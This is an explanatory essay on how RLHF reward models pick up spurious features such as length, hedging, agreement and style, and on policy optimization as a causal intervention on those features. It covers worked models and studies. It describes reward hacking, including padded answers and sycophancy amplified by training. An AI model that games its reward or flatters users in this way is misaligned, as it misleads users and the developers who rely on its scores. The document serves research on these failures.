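# Policy optimization as intervention on features spuriously correlated with reward

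## Reward models, policies and the difference between observing and setting a feature

Developers of chat assistants usually finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This method is popular because scoring an answer takes almost no time, while a careful human judgement takes minutes. Its weakness is that the score tracks quality partly through surface features of an answer, such as length, flattery or expressed confidence, and training changes those features.

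Length is the standard example. Raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, often because a careful answer needs space to cover the exceptions and explain the steps. A reward model fitted to those choices gives longer answers higher scores. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including padding, so the answers start to restate the question, add unnecessary caveats and repeat themselves at the end.

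In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward score came from longer answers when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human-labelled examples of long answers to open questions, training increased the average answer from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. The gain within bins was only 2% of the total gain. It was 27% on synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, so length explained less of the gain there. The 2% figure is uncertain because answers had grown so much that few bins held answers from both before and after training. In a run where training was constrained more tightly and answers stayed shorter, the figure was 15%.

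Length is only the easiest feature to count. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as one of its reward signals, and that both the offline benchmarks and the A/B tests had looked good.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

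The raw material is preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label saying which one a rater preferred. The rater can be a person or another language model, and in the Stack Exchange data a count of upvotes does the job. To turn such labels into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is the logistic function of the score difference:

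$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A wins half the time when the scores are equal, 73% of the time when its score is one point higher, and 95% of the time when it is three points higher. The reward model is a neural network that computes $r$, and it is trained to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

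The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing. The labels also don't record why an answer was preferred. Suppose that every careful answer in the data is long, every hasty one is short, and the careful ones win 73% of the time. A reward model that gives one point for care then fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives one point for length, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) traces reward-model bias to this problem. In practice, reward models give at least some of the credit to length. When *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted reward-model scores for 4,000 answers from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the scores rose strongly with length.

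The policy is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Before optimization, it is called the base policy. In each round of reinforcement learning, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then responds to the next batch. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many newer experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with those of the others sampled for the same prompt. Both methods maximize a proxy reward, here the reward model's score, in place of the true reward, which is the quality one actually wants.

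Since the proxy is imperfect, developers add a KL penalty, which measures how far the current policy's response distribution is from the base policy's. The penalty is small when the two policies give similar probabilities to the same responses, and it grows when the current policy gives high probability to responses that are very unlikely under the base policy. A number called beta sets its strength. The best policy under this trade-off has an exact formula, which reweights the base policy's responses by their exponentiated reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, so the scale of the scores matters even when their ranking does not change.

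Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main way to limit over-optimization in practice, and it does reduce padding. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it on WebGPT, answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy departs from the base policy, not on whether the departure adds a missing step or a redundant paragraph.

Best-of-N has a similar effect without training. It draws N responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Because it is easy to set up, researchers often use it to test how a reward model behaves under optimization pressure before doing a full training run.

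### Observing a feature and setting it

Whether longer answers are better is a separate question from whether lengthening an answer improves it. The vocabulary for distinguishing the two comes from statistics and economics. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019) quotes a story by the econometrician Leamer. A farmer notices that crops do better under trees where birds roost, and concludes that bird droppings are good for crops. Another farmer looks at the same data and credits the shade.

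Some invented numbers make the disagreement exact. Half the rows in the field lie under trees, have droppings on them and yield 12 sacks each. The other half lie in the open, have no droppings and yield 10. The expected yield of rows that have droppings is

$$E[\text{yield} \mid \text{droppings}] = 12$$

Before buying a cartload of droppings, though, the farmer needs to know what the rows would yield if he spread droppings on all of them, trees or no trees. The do-operator, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks this other quantity:

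$$E[\text{yield} \mid do(\text{droppings})]$$

If shade causes the whole difference in yield, spreading the cartload of droppings leaves the shaded rows at 12 and the open rows at 10, for an average of 11, the same as now. If droppings cause the whole difference, every row will yield 12. Both explanations fit the existing field perfectly, but buying the cartload raises the yield only if the second is correct.

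Spreading the droppings is an intervention because it sets a variable directly, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, an intervention removes every arrow into the variable and leaves the others alone. Here, the cart removes the arrow from trees to droppings. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the most extreme version of the contrast between observing and setting a variable. In its example, a hidden variable equals 1 with probability $p$, and X and Y both copy it. Observing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at $p$.

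If shade is what affects the yield, the trees are a confounder, a common cause that makes droppings and yield correlate although neither affects the other. If droppings are what affects the yield, they are a mediator, a variable that carries the effect of one thing to another, as tar deposits do between smoking and lung cancer in an example that Imbens discusses.

Here, care corresponds to the trees, length to the droppings and quality to the yield. $E[\text{quality} \mid \text{long}]$ is the expected quality of answers that are long, which is high in preference data because so many long answers are careful. $E[\text{quality} \mid do(\text{long})]$ is the expected quality of answers that someone has made long. If care is purely a confounder, lengthening a hasty answer does not improve it, and length is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the true reward in the data but changing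 it alone does not raise that reward.

In real data, length is also partly a mediator. Adding a missing step to an explanation improves it and makes it longer. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may reflect informativeness and so may be legitimate to optimize. Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature without the do-operator, by whether the expected true reward still varies with the feature when the prompt and the other measured features are held fixed. They present this as a conservative stand-in for the causal definition, because preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causal.

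There are also many ways to make an answer longer. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the base policy and kept the longest, which is best-of-N with length as the score. The average length rose from 100 to 141 tokens, but simulated raters preferred these answers to ordinary base-policy answers only 48% of the time, so the extra length did not help. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended on length alone. With the KL penalty, the answers averaged 118 tokens, shorter than the best-of-N answers, but had a 56% win rate, close to the 58% from training on the real reward model. Without the penalty, they averaged 167 tokens and had a 53% win rate.

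The simulated raters were language models that may have a length bias, but such a bias would have favoured the 141-token answers over the 118-token ones. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy lengthened its answers with description instead. The intervention $do(\text{long})$ is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies how the answers are lengthened.

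### A cheap score and a few expert labels

Expert labels, meaning costly, trusted judgements of the true reward, would show directly whether the longer answers are better, but there are never enough of them. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is an early treatment of this kind of shortage, in which an agent must act well across many environments although its reward is available in only a few. With language models, a cheap proxy usually scores every response, experts score a small sample, and the average difference between the proxy's and experts' scores on that sample estimates the proxy's bias.

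Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the statistics. Write $f$ for the cheap score and $Y$ for the expert label. With $N$ responses that have only the cheap score (marked with a tilde) and $n$ that have both, their estimate of average quality is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

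Suppose the proxy averages 7.0 over 10,000 responses. Experts label another 100, on which the proxy averages 7.1 and the experts average 6.3. The proxy scores these responses 0.8 too high on average, so the corrected average is 7.0 − 0.8 = 6.2. This correction removes the proxy's bias however bad the proxy is, but a good proxy makes the estimate more precise. If proxy scores and expert labels both have a standard deviation of 2, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is about ±0.20, compared with ±0.39 from the 100 expert labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that puts an adjustable weight on the proxy. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a well-chosen weight its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the expert labels alone.

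The basic guarantee rests on the assumption that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat some kinds of distribution shift as an extension.

Subtracting 0.8 from every score can correct an estimated average, but it would not change the trained policy, because training depends only on the score differences between responses to the same prompt. A bias correction that is useful for training therefore has to depend on a feature of the response. If the proxy overrates answers in the labelled sample by one point for every extra 100 tokens, the developer can subtract one point per 100 tokens or use one of several more elaborate methods. The responses used to estimate or test such a correction form the audit set, and they often come from the base policy or a fixed benchmark.

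### The thesis in three steps

The claim that policy optimization is an intervention on spurious features has three parts, any of which could be wrong or true only under some conditions.

The correlation comes from observed data. Ordinarily nobody lengthens an answer and asks the rater to rate it again, so the reward model learns something close to $E[\text{quality} \mid \text{long}]$. This is harmless for ranking answers like those in the data. It is also harmless under optimization to the extent that lengthening an answer improves it.

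The policy then changes the feature. Training reinforces length whatever its cause, so care no longer determines which answers are long. This differs from setting length by hand, because the update raises the probability of responses that the base policy could already produce, some of which are long because they are careful.

Finally, a correction estimated on the base policy's responses can become wrong as training changes the policy. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are careful, long and worth 8 points, and the other half are hasty, short and worth 4. A reward model that looks only at length, giving 8 to long answers and 4 to short ones, makes no errors on these responses, so the estimated correction would be zero even if experts labeled thousands of them. If training then pads the hasty answers, every answer scores 8 but half are still worth 4. The reward model now overrates the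 average answer by 2 points because it relies on length, which had caused no errors in the labeled responses.

Real reward models are never this simple, and how far the error moves in practice has to be measured. Researchers who work with few labels already plan for some movement. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine scarce trusted labels with abundant model-made ones. When they train a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons, they tune the strength of their correction gradually over the run. For GRPO, where the responses change with the policy, they instead estimate the proxy's bias again at every step, using newly sampled responses that have both trusted and model-made scores.

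## How a reward model comes to score length and tone

In preference data, the longer of two answers is usually the preferred one. Several causal explanations fit this pattern, but they imply different results when someone makes an answer longer.

### Three graphs, one correlation

Thoroughness may make answers both longer and better, with length having no effect of its own. Length may itself improve answers by making room for content the reader needs. Or raters may be biased toward long answers, even when the extra length adds no quality.

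| Graph | Arrows | Rater's choice if someone lengthens an answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | length ← thoroughness → quality → choice | no change | no change |
| Real effect | length → content → quality → choice | moves towards the longer version | rises |
| Rater bias | length → choice | moves towards the longer version | no change |

Lengthening here means adding words the way the writers in the data do, so if length has a real effect, the new words add content.

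If long answers win 73% of comparisons, any of the three graphs could be the reason. One test is to have raters compare each short answer with a lengthened version of it. If thoroughness is the common cause, the longer version wins half the time. If length has a real effect, or if raters are biased toward it, the longer version wins 73% of the time. Only expert labels can separate those two explanations, because ordinary raters favor the longer version under both.

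The explanations also differ in where the error enters, if there is one. With a common cause, the raters judge correctly, but the reward model wrongly attributes higher quality to length. With rater bias, the labels are wrong, and a reward model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce the bias. If length really does improve answers, rewarding it is not an error, at least until the answers contain everything the reader needs.

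Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw a similar graph for the reward model's score. A response has causal features and non-causal ones such as length, and in an ordinary reward model both affect the score. Changing only the length of a maths solution can then change its score even though the solution is no better. They propose that the score should be statistically independent of the non-causal features. Taken literally, this is too strict when thoroughness is a common cause of length and score. A reward model that scored thoroughness perfectly and ignored length would still give longer answers higher scores on average, because thorough answers are longer. The useful requirement is that the score stays the same when someone changes only the length.

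### Why more comparisons do not settle the question

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences within a prompt, so the labels cannot determine a shift $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one of them adds ten points to every answer to a coding question. As Lamparth and colleagues note, the shift does not change the best policy under a KL penalty, but it does affect measurements of length bias that pool scores from many prompts. If coding questions have long answers and a high $b(x)$, length and score will correlate across the pool even when length has no effect within any prompt.

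The labels also leave open how to divide the credit among features that occur together. Let $\Delta c$ and $\Delta \ell$ be the differences in care and length between two answers, on comparable scales, and let the reward model give them weights $w_c$ and $w_\ell$:

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=w_c\,\Delta c+w_\ell\,\Delta \ell$$

If the two differences are equal in every pair, the labels determine only the sum $w_c+w_\ell$. Weights of 3 and −2 fit exactly as well as 1 and 0, so the labels don't determine even the sign of the weight on length.

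Lamparth and colleagues describe this underdetermination as independent of sample size. That is strictly true when the features coincide perfectly. In real data some careful answers are short, and comparisons that include them help separate the weights, though slowly. When two features in a linear regression have a correlation of 0.95, estimating each weight to a given precision takes about ten times as many observations as when they are uncorrelated. The reward model also needs some internal measure of care before it can give care any weight. And more ordinary comparisons cannot separate a real effect from rater bias, because the raters choose the longer answer in both cases.

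### When the labels themselves lean

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that rater bias may not be fixed, because sustained stress during annotation may change which answers people prefer. They propose that this would appear in a model's output as intense emotional support that validates the user's feelings early and strongly.

They let the score depend on the rater's state $s$, so that the reward model is fitted to an average over states:

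$$\bar p(A \succ B \mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,A\mid s)-r(x,B\mid s)\big)\big]$$

For example, suppose rested raters split evenly between a plain answer and a warmly reassuring one, while strained raters choose the reassuring one 73% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the reassuring answer wins 59% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.37 points higher. Collecting a hundred times more labels from the same workforce would only make the 0.37 estimate more precise. Averaging would remove the effect if strain pushed raters in random directions, but not if it pushes most of them the same way. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either, since people who work under the same conditions may share the same shift.

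Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with an audit plan and five testable predictions, but report no measured effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how much of it applies to preference ranking. Available datasets rarely include raters' workload or what they had read beforehand.

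### An early test with a known true reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues generated the labels from a known true reward, so they could rule out rater bias. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. With 52,326 comparisons per task, the reward models correctly predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons.

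Policies trained on these reward models nevertheless did badly, succeeding 10% of the time at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the policies that did worse, so the problem was the reward model and not the reinforcement learning. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed had correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the reward model had given it a small positive weight.

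The scratching task shows the limits of adding data. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the relevant information and tried more comparisons, a larger network, noise-free labels and removing irrelevant inputs, but the policy still failed. Performance improved sharply only when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had completed a scratch. They suspect that reward models pick up consistent relations among a few variables and miss a true relation that involves many. Length and thoroughness differ in much the same way, because length is a single number while thoroughness depends on the whole text and on the question.

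These were small networks with two hidden layers, and a pretrained language model has already learned far more about what makes an explanation good, so the failure rates are weak evidence about chat assistants. Still, large reward models can also rely heavily on the form of a response. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) deleted the question from the input of a reward model for mathematics and used the model to choose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.1% without the question and 66.5% with it, compared with 64.4% for the policy without selection. Changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores more than deleting the question did, so the question's content did affect the scores. However, the model had learned from correctness labels, and the experiment did not vary length or tone.

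### Features that are spurious only in part

In the feeding task, the misleading feature was the distance between spoon and mouth. The robot approached the patient from the front in nearly all its attempts. On those attempts, a signed difference in position predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the spoon's position was relevant to the task.

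Length can mislead in a similar way. Suppose half of the extra words in a dataset are needed steps, worth 2 points per 100 words, and the other half are padding, worth nothing. A reward model that detects only length learns to give 1 point per 100 extra words. This is correct on average for these answers, but it undervalues every needed step and overvalues all the padding. Length as a whole is therefore neither simply spurious nor simply relevant, because the extra words include both steps and padding.

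Length also varies with tone. Turning "The answer is 12" into "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" adds seven words. If a reward model marks down hedging, some of its apparent penalty on long answers may be a penalty on hedges. Flattery can also go along with shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, choosing posts where other users had said yes. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers asked for a bare verdict separately, the verdict had no reliable relation to length. In these data, a reward model that favours short answers would tend to favour the ones that excuse the user.

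Lamparth and colleagues classify each feature as a whole and acknowledge that length may count as relevant under their definition even when only part of its relation to quality is genuine. Separating the genuine and spurious parts of a feature requires expert labels, edits to responses or stronger assumptions about the data.

### Tone, agreement, order and style in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model. It scores only 26% on RewardBench 2, against 70% to 89% for the others, so it is more useful as a historical baseline than as a strong model.

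Answer order gives the cleanest test, because moving an option within a list does not change whether it is correct. The researchers put the correct option of multiple-choice questions in each of four positions. For the four newer models, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. When the options were listed in a sentence instead, the Skywork model built on Llama had a 24-point accuracy gap on grade-school maths between questions with the correct option first and those with it last, but no gap on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Overall, the newer models favoured the first option, while DeBERTa favoured the last.

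The hedging test added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. A reward model should score the direct version higher when the answer is correct and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. On the maths questions, however, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 1% to 6% of the time. Hedging also reduced how often correct answers beat wrong ones, with an average drop of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. The bias was weaker on some other datasets, and on one of them the AllenAI model favoured the hedged version of wrong answers 63% of the time.

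On the maths questions, the newer reward models scored a direct correct answer above its hedged version at least 99% of the time, whether or not they could pick out the correct answer. This preference might have been reasonable if it had been limited to questions they could judge well. In a related test, the researchers attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the level a reward model favoured tracked the model's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

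To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's guess to the question, and kept only questions that the reward model got right without the guess. When the guess was wrong, the newer models scored agreement with it highest on 24% to 58% of questions, and DeBERTa did so on 63%. When the guess was correct, the newer models favoured agreement 84% to nearly 100% of the time. Agreement is another partly spurious feature, since a user who is right deserves it. When they tried to remove the internal signal for agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without losing some agreement with users who were right, or causing some other drawback.

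The result on style is harder to interpret. The researchers took 4,800 responses to real user prompts and calculated how probable each one was under a given language model, relative to nine others. They correlated this measure of the model's style with the reward score. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues regard this as contamination of the reward. However, the comparison does not hold quality fixed, and text in that style might be better on these prompts, so a common cause could produce this correlation, as it could the one between length and preference. A preference for text from related models does not fully explain the effect either, since the smallest Skywork model's scores had a slight negative correlation with the style of Qwen3-0.6B,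 the model it was built on.

### Length can lower the score

Fein and colleagues tested length on grade-school maths, where a solution can get longer while its answer stays correct. A language model wrote correct solutions averaging 171 words and incorrect ones averaging 184, then expanded the correct ones to 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often before and after the expansion. The first column of numbers below gives the change in that rate. The other columns give correlations between length and score in answers that nobody had deliberately lengthened, both among 64 answers to the same prompt and across answers pooled from many prompts. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions.

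| Reward model | Change after lengthening (points) | Same prompt, AlpacaEval | Same prompt, maths | Pooled, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.168 | +0.297 | +0.611 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −0.061 | +0.030 | +0.369 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | +0.134 | +0.022 | +0.267 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | +0.065 | −0.005 | +0.296 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | +0.088 | −0.024 | +0.465 |

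DeBERTa favours longer answers in every column. It picked the correct solution about half the time at normal length and 84% of the time when the correct solution was much longer, which reflects its preference for length more than its mathematical ability. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the developers' efforts to curate the training data so that the models would not favour verbose answers. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models and did not train versions with and without the curation.

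The pooled correlations are positive for all five models, including those that penalized the lengthened solutions. They reflect the arbitrary shifts between prompts as well as any real tendency for better answers to be longer. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the shifts. The correlations for the newer models then become small, and are negative for AllenAI on AlpacaEval and for the two Qwen-based models on maths. Even these correlations mix the effect of length with the effects of other differences between long and short answers.

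The lengthening experiment comes closest to changing length alone, but its rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and context, so style and information density changed too. The solutions also became nearly three times as long, an unusually large increase. A reward model could penalize that kind of expansion and still favour a modest increase in length on an open-ended question.

Developers therefore need to measure the direction of the bias for the reward model and kind of prompt they will use. A standard length penalty would be a poor choice for the AllenAI model on these maths problems, because the model already scored the wrong solution above the lengthened correct one 44% of the time.

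## What policy optimization does to those features, and when it counts as an intervention

A reward model's weight on length does no harm until a policy is trained against it. The effect then depends on how training lengthens the answers, and the term "intervention" fits some ways of lengthening them much better than others.

### The policy that training aims for

Write $\pi_0$ for the base policy, $\pi$ for any candidate policy and $r$ for the proxy reward. With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximize for a prompt $x$ is

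$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Now multiply the base policy's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the number $Z(x)$ that makes the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

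The first term is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. If one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 at beta = 1 and about 22,000 at beta = 0.1.

The formula also gives the feature drift, which is the change in a feature's average value between two policies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that for any bounded feature $g$

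$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

A feature therefore increases when it correlates with high scores among the base policy's responses, even if the reward model gives it no weight.

The formula becomes simpler when the features of the base policy's responses have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $S$, and the proxy is a weighted sum of them with coefficients $c$. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{c\cdot\phi/\beta}$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features, gives another normal density with the same covariances. Only the averages move:

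$$\text{drift}=\frac{Sc}{\beta}$$

Each feature shifts by the weighted sum of its covariances with the scored features, divided by beta, where each weight is the scored feature's weight in the reward. A policy can therefore become more thorough when trained on a reward model that detects only length, and a length penalty can make answers more confident.

### When the old correlation survives

If the scores have an upper limit, one can sample from the exact optimum $\pi^*$ without any training by drawing responses from the base policy and keeping each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. This doesn't change any response, so the long answers that are kept are long for the same reasons as the base policy's other long answers. In the vocabulary of the do-operator, this is observing, because it conditions on a response having been kept and doesn't set any variable.

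Suppose that the proxy depends on a response only through its length $\ell$. All 300-word answers to a prompt then have the same chance of being kept, and if 70% of them were careful before, 70% of them are careful afterwards. In general,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,\ell)=\pi_0(y\mid x,\ell)$$

The exact optimum changes the proportion of answers of each length but not the quality of answers of a given length. The old correlation between length and quality still holds, so the reward model's estimate of $E[\text{quality}\mid\text{long}]$ is the right quantity for predicting the result.

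When a proxy scores many features, the same argument applies to the total score. Among responses to one prompt with the same score, the optimum leaves the distribution of responses unchanged. Best-of-N does too, because it selects only by score. But this holds only within a prompt. If answers to some questions lengthen more than answers to others, the mix of questions among 300-word answers changes, which can change the pooled relation between length and quality.

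A small model makes the difference between selection and intervention exact. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its thoroughness and its padding, all measured relative to the base policy's average. Under the base policy, thoroughness and padding vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.25 respectively. The true reward is thoroughness. Among the base policy's answers, an answer's expected thoroughness is 1/1.25 = 0.8 times its length, so the most accurate reward model that uses only length assigns a proxy reward of 0.8 × length.

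At beta = 1, the exact optimum raises average thoroughness by 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and average padding by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Length rises by 1, and the proxy and true rewards each rise by 0.8. The true reward rises as much as the reward model predicted, even though the model scores length, which has no effect of its own on the true reward.

Another policy writes the base policy's answers and adds one unit of padding to each. Length again rises by 1 and the proxy reward by 0.8, but the true reward doesn't change. This policy has intervened on length, because something other than thoroughness determines the extra words.

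Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that reward models learn only an association, and that maximizing their scores changes surface features without affecting the true preference. The exact optimum above is a counterexample. His conclusion follows from assuming a causal graph with no path from the response to the true preference, which means no policy could improve it. He supports the claim with an argument, not an experiment.

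### What pushes real training towards padding

In this model, the KL penalty is larger for a change in padding than for an equal change in thoroughness, because padding varies less in the base policy. Moving thoroughness and padding by $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_P$ gives a KL divergence of $\Delta_T^2/2+2\Delta_P^2$, which is 0.4 for the exact optimum and 2.0 for the padding policy. At beta = 1, the padding policy's penalty exceeds its 0.8 gain in proxy reward, so it does worse than the base policy. If a trained policy pads heavily, either the assumptions of the example have failed or training has not reached its optimum.

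The assumption that the reward model scores only length usually fails. Suppose it also rewards closing summaries, with a weight of 1, and that summaries have a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.4 with padding and none with thoroughness. The exact optimum now raises padding by 0.6 instead of 0.2, while thoroughness still rises by 0.8. Length rises by 1.4, so the old relation between length and quality would predict a true gain of 1.12. At every length, answers are now worth 0.32 less than the base policy's answers of that length. The new policy still only selects from the base policy's responses, but anyone who tracks only length would see that the old relation no longer holds.

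Training also moves toward the optimum gradually. If gradient updates can adjust average thoroughness and average padding separately, the first updates raise both at the same rate, because an extra unit of either raises the proxy reward by 0.8 and the KL penalty is almost flat close to the base policy. The optimum has a thoroughness-to-padding ratio of four to one, but a run that has no KL penalty or stops early can stay near one to one.

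Policy optimization adds more padding relative to thoroughness if padding is easier to change. When the same small change to the network's weights moves padding three times as far as thoroughness, padding rises nine times as fast, because its gradient is three times as steep and each step along that gradient has three times the effect. Padding seems likely to be easier to change in language models, since a habit of restating the question works on every prompt, while the missing step in an explanation is different each time. But this is a conjecture about how networks learn, not a consequence of the formula.

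| How the policy adds one unit of length | Padding | True reward | Proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum at beta = 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.40 |
| Thoroughness and padding at the same rate | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.63 |
| Padding nine times as fast | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 | 1.63 |
| Padding only | +1.0 | 0 | +0.8 | 2.00 |

The proxy reward is the same in every row, so a developer who watches only the score could not tell these policies apart.

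The assumption of a normal distribution can also fail, especially for responses that the base policy almost never gives. Suppose a response has a base probability of one in a million and scores three points above all the others. At beta = 1 it becomes about 20 times more likely but stays very rare. At beta = 0.2 its relative probability rises by a factor of 3.3 million, and it makes up about three quarters of the policy's output. The preference data probably contain nothing like it, so its high score is an extrapolation.

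### Is this just covariate shift?

A statistician might object that causal language adds nothing here, because optimization seems to be a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Training changes how often the policy gives a particular answer to a question, but not how good that answer is.

The objection is correct for whole responses, but it can fail for features, which people use to summarize texts because nobody can learn the quality of every possible text separately. In the example, an answer one unit longer than the base average is worth 0.8 if the base policy wrote it, but 0 on average if the padding policy did. The relation between length and quality has changed, even though the quality of each text has not. Lamparth and colleagues make a similar point about the reward model. They measure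 its reliance on a feature by the coefficient in the best linear fit, which depends on the responses included in the fit.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each old response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In theory, this works for whole responses. In the padding example, with 100 labelled responses from the base policy, the weights for the exact optimum are even enough that the sample is equivalent to about 45 fresh labels. For the padding policy, the same sample is equivalent to fewer than two, because the base policy hardly ever padded that much.

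The causal description also predicts when the relation between length and quality will break. If thoroughness causes both, the relation breaks to the extent that something else starts to determine length. Intervention is therefore a matter of degree, and one can measure it by comparing the quality of equally long answers to the same prompt before and after training. A drop in quality can also come from selection on other scored features, as with the closing summaries, so the comparison should hold those fixed as well.

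### Goodhart, Lucas and the variants

Economists encountered this problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A year later Robert Lucas criticized predicting the effect of a new economic policy from relations in historical data. He argued that those relations depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently once the policy changes. For example, low unemployment may have gone along with high inflation in the past, but a government that deliberately keeps inflation high can't count on low unemployment, because firms and workers will come to expect the inflation and set wages accordingly.

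The relation between length and thoroughness is similar, since it depends on how the base policy writes, and training changes how the policy writes. The language-model case is simpler in one respect, because the standard of quality can stay fixed while the policy changes, whereas in an economy nearly everything may react.

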